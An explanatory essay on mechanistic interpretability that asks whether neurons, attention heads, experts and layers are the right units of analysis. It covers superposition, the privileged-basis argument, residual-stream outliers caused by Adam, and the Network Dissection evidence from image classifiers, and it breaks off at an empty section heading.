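# Are neurons, attention heads, experts and layers the right units for understanding a neural network?

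## The parts of a network and what would make one the right unit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Engineers decide how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and which parts feed into which. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Nobody decides what any particular part will end up doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find this out by studying the computation inside a trained network.

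To understand a neural network, researchers have to choose which units to study. A mechanic can study an engine part by part because its designers made each pump and valve for a job. A network also has parts, including neurons, attention heads, experts and layers, but nothing in training forces the learned functions to follow the divisions between them. This doubt is old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite two works from 1986. Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed how many units can share the representation of a single concept, and Hinton separately trained networks whose neurons encoded interpretable features. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from more than a dozen institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural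 components". Whether they are right depends on what the components are and on what a good unit has to do.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the text "The capital of France is", a model should continue with "Paris". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then processes all the tokens in parallel. This example follows the last token, "is".

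The model begins by looking up the token in a table, the embedding, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum that every later block reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way blocks exchange information. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

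Two kinds of block take turns adding to the stream. An attention block contains several attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information from one position to another. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, by comparing a "query" vector derived from the stream at i with a "key" vector derived from the stream at j. It then adds the following to the stream at i, where x_j is the stream at position j and W_V and W_O are learned matrices:

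output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

The weights A determine where the head reads, and the product W_O W_V determines what it copies, so a researcher can study the two separately. At "is", some head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about the country. Elhage and colleagues showed that running each head alone and summing the outputs is equivalent to the usual implementation, which makes the heads look entangled because it stacks their results and applies one large matrix to the stack. A head is therefore at least a candidate for separate study.

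The other kind of block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, the up projection, to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It passes each number through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Then it multiplies the list by a second matrix, the down projection, and adds the resulting vector, the MLP output, to the stream. Each number in the long list, taken after the nonlinearity, is a neuron. The coordinates of the MLP output are weighted sums of many neurons, not neurons themselves.

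In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer can have several MLP blocks, called experts, side by side. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few that score highest, so two neighbouring tokens may pass through quite different weights.

A layer consists of an attention block and the MLP block or experts that follow it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" has the highest score.

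Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer model, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, and about as many neurons read from the stream after that layer. This means that not every neuron can have its own coordinate in the stream.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers hope to find features in these parts. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation under way, that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve at a particular spot in an image or the fact that a sentence's subject is plural. A more exact definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count. Restricting the term to properties that humans understand would exclude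 any unfamiliar chemistry that a protein-folding model might have discovered. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. This definition also assumes that features belong in single neurons if the network is large enough, which is part of what is in dispute.

Most work treats a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the coordinates of a vector, and measures the feature's strength by how far the vector extends in that direction. A single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis. A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour.

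A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the standard example of a polysemanticneuron, one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

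Suppose that feature A switches on neuron 1, feature B switches on neuron 2, and feature C switches on both. A later layer can then recover the features from the two neurons' activations with three simple formulas.

| Features present | n1 | n2 | A: ReLU(n1 − n2) | B: ReLU(n2 − n1) | C: ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
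| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to A and C, and neuron 2 responds to B and C. Both are polysemantic, but the later layer can recover all three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. When A and B are present together, as in the last row, the neurons respond exactly as they do to C, an error called interference. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present, so that they rarely occur together.

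Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such schemes on their own. Each network compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximated the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

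Without the ReLU, none of this happens. For the purely linear network the training loss behaves roughly like this, with I_i the importance of feature i and W_i its direction:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the increase in the second sum always cancels the gain from an extra feature. A ReLU on the output reduces the harm from overlap, because when only one feature is active, any negative value the overlap would produce becomes zero and adds no error. High-dimensional geometry also helps, because although a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

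These experiments show that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Their basic model also applies no nonlinearity to its hidden numbers, so these are not neurons in the sense above. The model therefore leaves open whether features have a reason to line up with neurons (the question of a "privileged basis").

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. A network might have fewer features than neurons but still represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons. Rotating the axes would then recover every feature, which no rotation can do under superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, says more generally that the architecture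 fixes the axes and training determines the feature directions, so the two need not match. A unit may also sometimes appear polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognize the feature it tracks. A reader of the post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a unit that tracks entropy. The unit is more active when things get warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher records it as polysemantic.

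### Three ways for parts and features to come apart

One part may carry several features, as neuron 1 does. This makes its connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Removal is also imprecise, because deleting the neuron damages every feature it carries.

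Several parts of the same kind may also share one feature, as the two neurons share C. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread across neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although they had expected to find another car neuron. Inspecting neurons one at a time will miss a feature like this, and there are too many groups to try without some guide, because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which for 300 neurons is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

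The third possibility is a feature that spans parts of different kinds, or several layers. An attention head might supply part of the feature, and neurons in the next three layers might supply the rest. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that representations in language models span layers. A method that analyzes one layer at a time will find only fragments of such a feature, however it groups the neurons in that layer.

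These faults can occur separately. If ten neurons shared one feature and did nothing else, each would be monosemantic but still too small a unit. Splitting neurons into finer pieces, one possible remedy for polysemanticity, would make the units even smaller.

### How to test a unit

A person should be able to describe a good unit briefly. The usual way to find a description is to collect the inputs that activate the unit most and look for what they have in common. This takes little work but easily misleads. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which people interpreted the same direction in the model's activations very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

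The description should then predict the unit's activity on inputs that weren't used to write it. To test this, a human or another language model reads the description and guesses how active the unit will be on new text, and a researcher compares the guesses with the real activations.

Changing a unit should have the effect that its description implies. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces the unit's activation with zero or its average and checks what the model does worse. In steering, the experimenter raises or lowers the activation to push the output in some direction. The experimenter can also copy the activation from one input to another, for example from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is", and check whether "Rome" becomes more likely. This test finds units that carry the difference between the two prompts but misses those that carry what the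 prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Finally, a few such units should account for a whole behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. They also ablate the circuit itself, and if much of the behaviour remains, the circuit is incomplete.

A unit can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Neuron 1 in the table has a short description, "A or C", that predicts its activation perfectly. But setting the neuron to zero while C is present changes the activations to (0, 1), which the later layer decodes as B. The ablation has replaced one feature with another, an effect the description doesn't predict.

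Whole layers have the opposite problem. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that everything the model computes has to pass through a layer's output. Replacing that output with its value on a different input makes the model give the answer to the different input. This effect is as large and predictable as it could be, but it doesn't explain how the model reached either answer. Ablation can also miss an attention head that the model uses, because other heads sometimes compensate when one is removed.

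Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such results by the kind of claim they can support. Observation shows that a unit's activity correlates with something. Intervention shows that changing the unit changes the output on average over the prompts tested. Neither establishes what would have happened on a particular prompt had the unit been different. Their running example is a chatbot refusing a harmful request. A classifier that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the layer computes it. Steering along a direction that a classifier reads accurately can also fail to change behaviour reliably. They add that automatically written descriptions can score well at prediction even on random structure. A high prediction score is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the causal tests deserve more weight.

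### Choosing the unit by the purpose

The survey by Mueller and colleagues, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, is organised around this problem. They group studies by the causal unit each study assumes, which they call a mediator, rather than by method, as earlier surveys did. They do this because studies using the same unit share its strengths and weaknesses, whatever method they apply. They consider a mediator good if it uses little of the network, covers many inputs, affects the behaviour in question and little else, and stays true to the original model. If the aim is explanation, people should also be able to understand it.

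No unit is best in every respect. A network has few layers, so a researcher can test every one, but each does too much to interpret. Neurons and heads are finer and still countable, but often polysemantic. Directions that cut across the neurons are finer still and tend to be easier to interpret. But there are infinitely many, so finding them requires training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may pick up patterns that the original network does not use.

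Mueller and colleagues therefore base the choice of unit on its purpose. They recommend directions found without supervision for explaining a behaviour when there is no theory of it yet. For testing a specific hypothesis, they suggest subspaces of several dimensions, fitted to pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. Neurons, heads or even whole layers may be enough for finding where something happens in a model, or for editing it.

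The survey cites mixed evidence for these recommendations. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that sparse-autoencoder features preserved more of a behaviour with fewer units than neurons did. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that directions identified using labelled examples were much more effective for steering than sparse autoencoders. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best place to edit a fact is not always where causal tests locate it.

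The meaning of "neuron" also varies. Mueller and colleagues apply the word to any coordinate of any activation vector, including the MLP output and the residual stream, and they acknowledge that this hides differences between locations. Poor results for "neurons" in that broad sense may come from vectors that have no nonlinearity applied to each coordinate, so they are not necessarily evidence against the activations inside the MLP block.

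## The residual stream and the privileged-basis argument

A basis is a choice of axes for writing a vector as a list of coordinates. Changing the basis changes the coordinates but not the vector. A computer stores every vector in a network as a list of numbers, so each one comes with a basis, but that basis can be as arbitrary as the meridian from which maps measure longitude. A single coordinate of an activation vector may therefore have no special meaning.

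A basis is privileged if something in the architecture or training encourages features to align with its axes. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues argued that the neurons of an MLP block form a privileged basis but that the residual stream doesn't have one. They reasoned that if the residual stream's axes can be changed and the weights adjusted so that every output stays the same, the network's behaviour can't depend on the choice of axes.

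### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity, and replace every residual stream vector x with Rx. Each block reads from the stream through a matrix W_in and writes to it through a matrix W_out. Two corrections make up for the rotation:

W_in → W_in Rᵀ

W_out → R W_out

The block now reads W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x, as before, so its attention patterns and neuron activations stay the same. If a is the vector that the block computes before its output matrix, it adds R W_out a to the stream, giving Rx + R W_out a = R(x + W_out a), which is the old stream rotated by R. The same holds after every later block. The unembedding also reads from the stream, so applying the same correction to it leaves every token's score unchanged.

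*DFRot* (2024) lists the matrices to correct in a LLaMA model. The embedding, the attention output matrices and the down projections write to the stream. The query, key and value matrices, the matrices that feed the MLP and the unembedding read from it. After the change, the stream's coordinates all hold different numbers, but the model behaves the same way. A claim such as "coordinate 412 tracks plurals" could therefore be true of only one of the two versions of the model.

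There is a complication, because blocks don't read the stream directly. A normalization step first brings the vector to a standard size. Most language models now use RMSNorm, which works as follows for a vector of d coordinates:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √((1/d) Σ_j x_j²)

The square root depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The model learns a separate gain g_i for each coordinate, and rescaling coordinates separately doesn't commute with rotating them. But the normalized vector goes straight into W_in, so one can multiply the gains into W_in and remove them from the normalization. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). This subtraction is a fixed linear operation, so one can build it into the matrices that write to the stream.

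In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with RMSNorm gives the same output under any rotation, and used these steps to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses the same equivalence to reduce the computation LayerNorm models need. Normalization somewhat limits the choice of matrix. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace R, with its inverse replacing Rᵀ.

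Ashkboos and colleagues used this symmetry to shrink large models. They rotated the residual streams so that the directions with the least variation fell on single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its zero-shot performance.

### Why neurons are different

The trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (3, −4). The ReLU turns these into (3, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get about (4.9, −0.7), which the ReLU turns into (4.9, 0). Rotating back gives (3.5, −3.5) instead of (3, 0). The ReLU removed the second neuron's input in the original calculation but a mixture of both inputs in the rotated one, so no correction to the next matrix can make the two agree in general.

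One can still swap two neurons along with their weights, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the network computes, but neither change mixes one neuron with another. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of them passed through a nonlinearity. Multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate depends on the choice of axes, just as applying ReLU to each coordinate does.

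The nonlinearity also favors aligning features with these axes. If a feature has a neuron to itself, the network can set a threshold for it and zero out weak or negative inputs, which are often interference from other features. A feature that runs diagonally across two neurons has no threshold of its own, because each neuron applies its threshold to a mixture of that feature and whatever else the neuron carries.

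Engineers run into this difference when they quantize a model, storing its numbers with only a few bits each. Rotating the activations first makes them easier to store this way. *ConQuR* (2026) merges one rotation of the residual stream into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. A rotation just before the down projection can't be merged into the previous matrix in the same way, because a nonlinearity comes between them, but the method can compute that rotation each time the model runs.

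### Heads, experts and layers

The same test applies to a head's value vectors, the products W_V x, which pass through W_O on their way back to the stream. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, though it can change every coordinate of the value vectors. Both ConQuR and *DartQuant* (2025) use this freedom, with a rotation as S. The individual coordinates of a head's value vectors are therefore as arbitrary as those of the stream.

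The boundary between two heads is firmer. Each head computes its attention weights with its own softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. Moving some of one head's values into another head would therefore average them with the wrong weights. The boundary weakens as the two heads' attention patterns become more alike. If both heads always attend to the same positions, what they copy can be divided between them in any way. Elhage and colleagues reported that two heads in a model do sometimes have the same pattern.

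The router has a similar role for experts. A neuron in expert 3 affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so moving it to expert 7 would change which tokens it affects. But if the router always chose two experts together, with equal weights, neurons could be moved between them without changing the layer's output.

Layers are the weakest candidates for the right units of understanding. A later block receives only the running sum, so its input is the same whether layers 10, 11 and 12 each write a third of some quantity along one direction or a single layer writes all of it. The order of the layers still limits what each one can compute, since a block can use only what earlier blocks have written.

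| Part | What can change without affecting the output | What the architecture fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Its axes, by one rotation shared by all layers | Nothing about single coordinates |
| MLP output | Its axes, together with the stream's | Nothing about single coordinates |
| Neurons | Their order and, with ReLU, their scale | Each neuron's axis, through the nonlinearity |
| Value vectors in a head | Their axes, by any invertible matrix | The space as a whole |
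| Queries and keys in a head | Their axes, though rotary position encodings remove much of this freedom | The match between a query and a key |
| Attention pattern | Nothing | Each weight's pair of token positions |
| Boundary between heads | The order of whole heads | What each head averages together, through its softmax |
| Boundary between experts | The order of whole experts | Which tokens each expert sees, through the router |
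| Boundary between layers | How layers divide up a quantity they can all compute | The order of computation |

### Coordinates that should not stand out

If the axes of a d-dimensional stream are arbitrary, a feature should point in a random direction relative to them and put roughly 1/√d of its size into each coordinate. No coordinate should stand out, yet in trained models some do. Tim Dettmers showed that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

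To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the coordinates of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

κ = mean((x_i − μ)⁴) / (mean((x_i − μ)²))²

The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction look like samples from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis of about d. (Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian.) The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. *SpinQuant* (2024) found the same pattern, with values above 200 in many layers before a random rotation and about 3 after it. A high value indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features with Gaussian strengths would produce that value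 even if they lined up with the axes.

Something in the model or its training was breaking the symmetry. LayerNorm was one possible cause, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. The researchers trained a model that instead used RMSNorm with one gain shared by all coordinates, an operation that works the same way under any rotation. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

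The researchers also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause. Adding a large number to a small one loses digits, so a network might do better to keep quantities of different sizes in different coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss of about 3.02 nats by only a tiny fraction. They then trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation throughout, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

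In the model with one shared rotation, rotating the activations back into the axes in which the blocks compute revealed outliers about as strong as those in the original model. The model with many different rotations had only faint traces of them. The layers seem to produce large outliers together, and only if they share the same axes.

### The optimizer as a cause

This left Adam, the usual training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient g, the vector of slopes of the loss. Adam keeps running averages of g_i and g_i² for each weight, m_i and v_i, and changes the weight by

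−η m_i / (√v_i + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, a gradient of (5, 0) moves the first weight by about η and leaves the second alone. Rotate the problem by 45 degrees and the gradient becomes (3.5, 3.5). Adam now moves both weights by η, so the step is 1.4 times as long. With SGD the step would simply have rotated. The 2023 experiments pointed to Adam by elimination, and Elhage and colleagues said that they hadn't proved it.

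In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. They concluded that Adam was the primary cause of the privileged basis, but left open exactly how it produces the alignment.

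SGD and Adam differ in more than how they treat axes, so a cleaner comparison would change only the treatment of axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces an optimizer for this purpose, OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into a random basis, applies Adam there and rotates the step back. In GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam, and accuracy was almost the same. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave a similar result.

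But these models also had a single gain shared across coordinates and a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored separate gains for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381. When they instead restored the ordinary softmax, it was 323. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, the extreme values were mostly at the first token, which heads tend to attend to when no other token is relevant. So either ordinary Adam or separate gains can create outliers without the other, as the 2023 experiments showed for Adam.

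Later work with other optimizers fits this mixed account. Muon and Shampoo adjust a weight matrix as a whole. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that both respect the rotational symmetry of a simple model made of two multiplied matrices, as plain gradient descent does, while Adam doesn't. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with a single shared gain and an extra learned matrix that spreads out the embedding's large values. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, against 1,819 for a standard model. In the ablation of these parts in the paper's repository, Muon alone, with no Adam anywhere, still gave 361.

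Many Muon runs still depend somewhat on the axes. *MUON+* (2026), for example, uses AdamW, a close variant of Adam, to train the embeddings, unembeddings and normalization gains. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that activations also become less Gaussian under a version of Shampoo, but much more gradually than under AdamW.

Adjusting Adam also helps. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grows less with a lower learning rate or a larger ε. A larger ε makes Adam's divisor more similar across weights, so Adam behaves more like SGD. Changing the optimizer after pretraining seems to matter less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for fine-tuning existing models and found small differences in kurtosis that didn't always favour Muon.

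Adam does benefit from the usual axes elsewhere in the network. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) rotated a model's parameter space, which changes far more than the residual stream, and Adam performed worse. GPT-2's training slowed by 16%. The 2023 rotations of the residual stream alone had no such effect.

### What the large coordinates do

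Outliers could come from the optimizer and still be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that they serve a function. *S2D* (2026) comes close to arguing that they are useless, calling their extreme size mostly an artefact of optimization and citing models that do as well without them.

They separate two kinds of outlier that a kurtosis figure can lump together. In Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token. Coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens, whatever the text. This second, persistent kind also appears in DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. In Qwen3-Next the largest value anywhere is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is still consistently above the rest. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also measures size and structure separately.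 For structure, it divides the largest coordinate's average absolute value by the median coordinate's. This ratio is high only if the same few coordinates are repeatedly large.

The persistent coordinates affect the others through normalization. Suppose a vector has 99 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its root mean square is about 10, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.1. The large one becomes about 10, but the model can give it a very small gain. Qiu and colleagues cite gains of 0.006 where the average is about 1, which would reduce it to 0.06. The large coordinate would then shrink all the others while contributing almost nothing itself.

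To see whether models need this, they trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model. Capping stream values at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, by 0.006. Attention was part of the reason. In a model with an added gate that let it scale down the output of attention, even a cap of 10 did not make training diverge, and it raised the loss by 0.003. They then added a second gate after RMSNorm so that the model could rescale its activations directly. The largest value fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly.

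The rescaling is therefore useful, but a model with another way to do it relies much less on huge coordinates. The gains may also explain why the rescaling tends to use single coordinates. A gain can suppress a large value only if it lies on one axis. If the value lay along a diagonal, every reading matrix would have to learn to ignore it. This would explain why outliers returned in Kaul and colleagues' models when the separate gains did. One can fold the gains into the weights after training, but during training they are separate numbers tied to the axes.

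### A reason to align is not alignment

These findings narrow the symmetry argument but don't refute it. Every rotation test supports it as a description of what a finished network computes, but it doesn't cover how training selects among equivalent networks. Adam and the gains bias training toward some of them, and the axes this favors need not be meaningful. The persistent outliers depend so little on the input that they can hardly carry information about it. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with the outlier coordinates, but they give no results. High kurtosis in the stream therefore doesn't justify interpreting its coordinates one at a time.

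The neuron basis, by contrast, is privileged for a reason that does concern features, but stronger pressures can outweigh that reason. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues gave reasons for optimism about interpreting neurons in language models. The nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions, and information can bypass an MLP block through the stream, so the neurons don't have to carry everything. Even so, they found neurons much harder to interpret than attention heads, which superposition would explain. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

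The residual stream can hold clear features as directions even without a privileged basis, but its coordinates don help in finding them. The same is true of the MLP output, and a later study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B directly compares the coordinates of that output with the neurons that produce it. Experiments can test the argument for neurons, because if features line up with the neuron axes, single neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same space. Researchers first made that comparison in image classifiers.

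## Neurons in image classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed set of categories. The first classifiers that researchers analyzed internally were convolutional networks. Their layers apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron produces a map of activations, one for each position. A nonlinearity, usually a ReLU, acts on each neuron separately, so the privileged-basis argument is a reason to expect features to align with neurons. Two early tests of whether they do led to opposite conclusions.

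### Random directions against single units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether a single unit is easier to interpret than a random mixture of units. Let φ(x) be the activations of a layer for the image x. For unit i, they searched images outside the training set for those that gave the largest value of

⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where e_i is the unit's own axis. They then replaced e_i with a random direction v and searched again. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an influential classifier of photographs from 2012, gave the same impression. They concluded that the units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They judged the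 images by eye and gave no score.

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated this conclusion as the default hypothesis and put a number on it. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit k, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and marks the regions above it as a mask M_k. It then compares the mask with the region L_c that people labelled as concept c:

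IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

This "intersection over union" is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the mask is small. If a concept covered 5% of the area, a mask covering 0.5% could not score above 0.1 even if it lay entirely inside the concept.

The main experiment used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Bau and colleagues multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix Q and counted how many different concepts still matched a unit. The count fell by 80%, and by less for smaller rotations. The rotation removes no information, because the next layer could apply Qᵀ first and then compute exactly what it did before. The concepts therefore matched the network's own axes far better than random ones, as the privileged-basis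 argument predicts.

Both results could be true, because they measure different things. A random direction across 256 units gives each unit a weight of roughly 1/16, positive or negative. If an image drives one unit to 50 while the others stay near 1, that unit adds about 3 to the total, while the other 255 partly cancel and together add or subtract about 1. The top few images for a random direction may therefore look alike because they are the top images for one or two of its units. Network Dissection scores many more responses, including those where other units dominate, and a random direction does worse on them.

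The choice of layer may also matter. Szegedy and colleagues asked their question about the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected, so each unit takes input from the whole image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in AlexNet's fully connected layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts, and one synthesized image for such a unit blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. If single units in these layers already mix concepts, replacing them with random directions loses less interpretability.

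Network Dissection also has limits. It counts units that match the same concept only once, so an 80% drop in different concepts needn't mean an 80% drop in interpretable units. It also misses concepts outside its list. People had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable, and raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for those units, against 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, includes a unit that people labelled "windows" and the method labelled "chequered".

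A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found many interpretable units in both supervised and unsupervised image models. But a match with one concept doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning. When a unit matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so a neuron that responded to both cats and cars would still have counted as interpretable.

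### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and their best evidence supported treating neurons as units. This 2014 classifier was trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An early layer called mixed3b contains neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. To test this description, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as much as possible. The resulting images contained curves, as did the photographs that activated the neurons most. Artificial curves activated a detector only when they were near its angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next began to respond.

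The connections were consistent with these neurons being curve detectors. The weights from earlier curve detectors formed the shape of a curve, and later neurons that detect circles and spirals used these neurons' output. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand to build their own curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals. They conceded that the original neurons might also respond to a second, rare stimulus.

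Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars. Feature visualization produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate targets. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory text, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. According to the text, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars excited the neuron.

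The car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons became the original example of superposition. Olah and colleagues thought that the same neurons could represent both because a car and a dog rarely appear in the same place, and that later neurons could detect the car from their combined activity.

### Cammarata's re-examination

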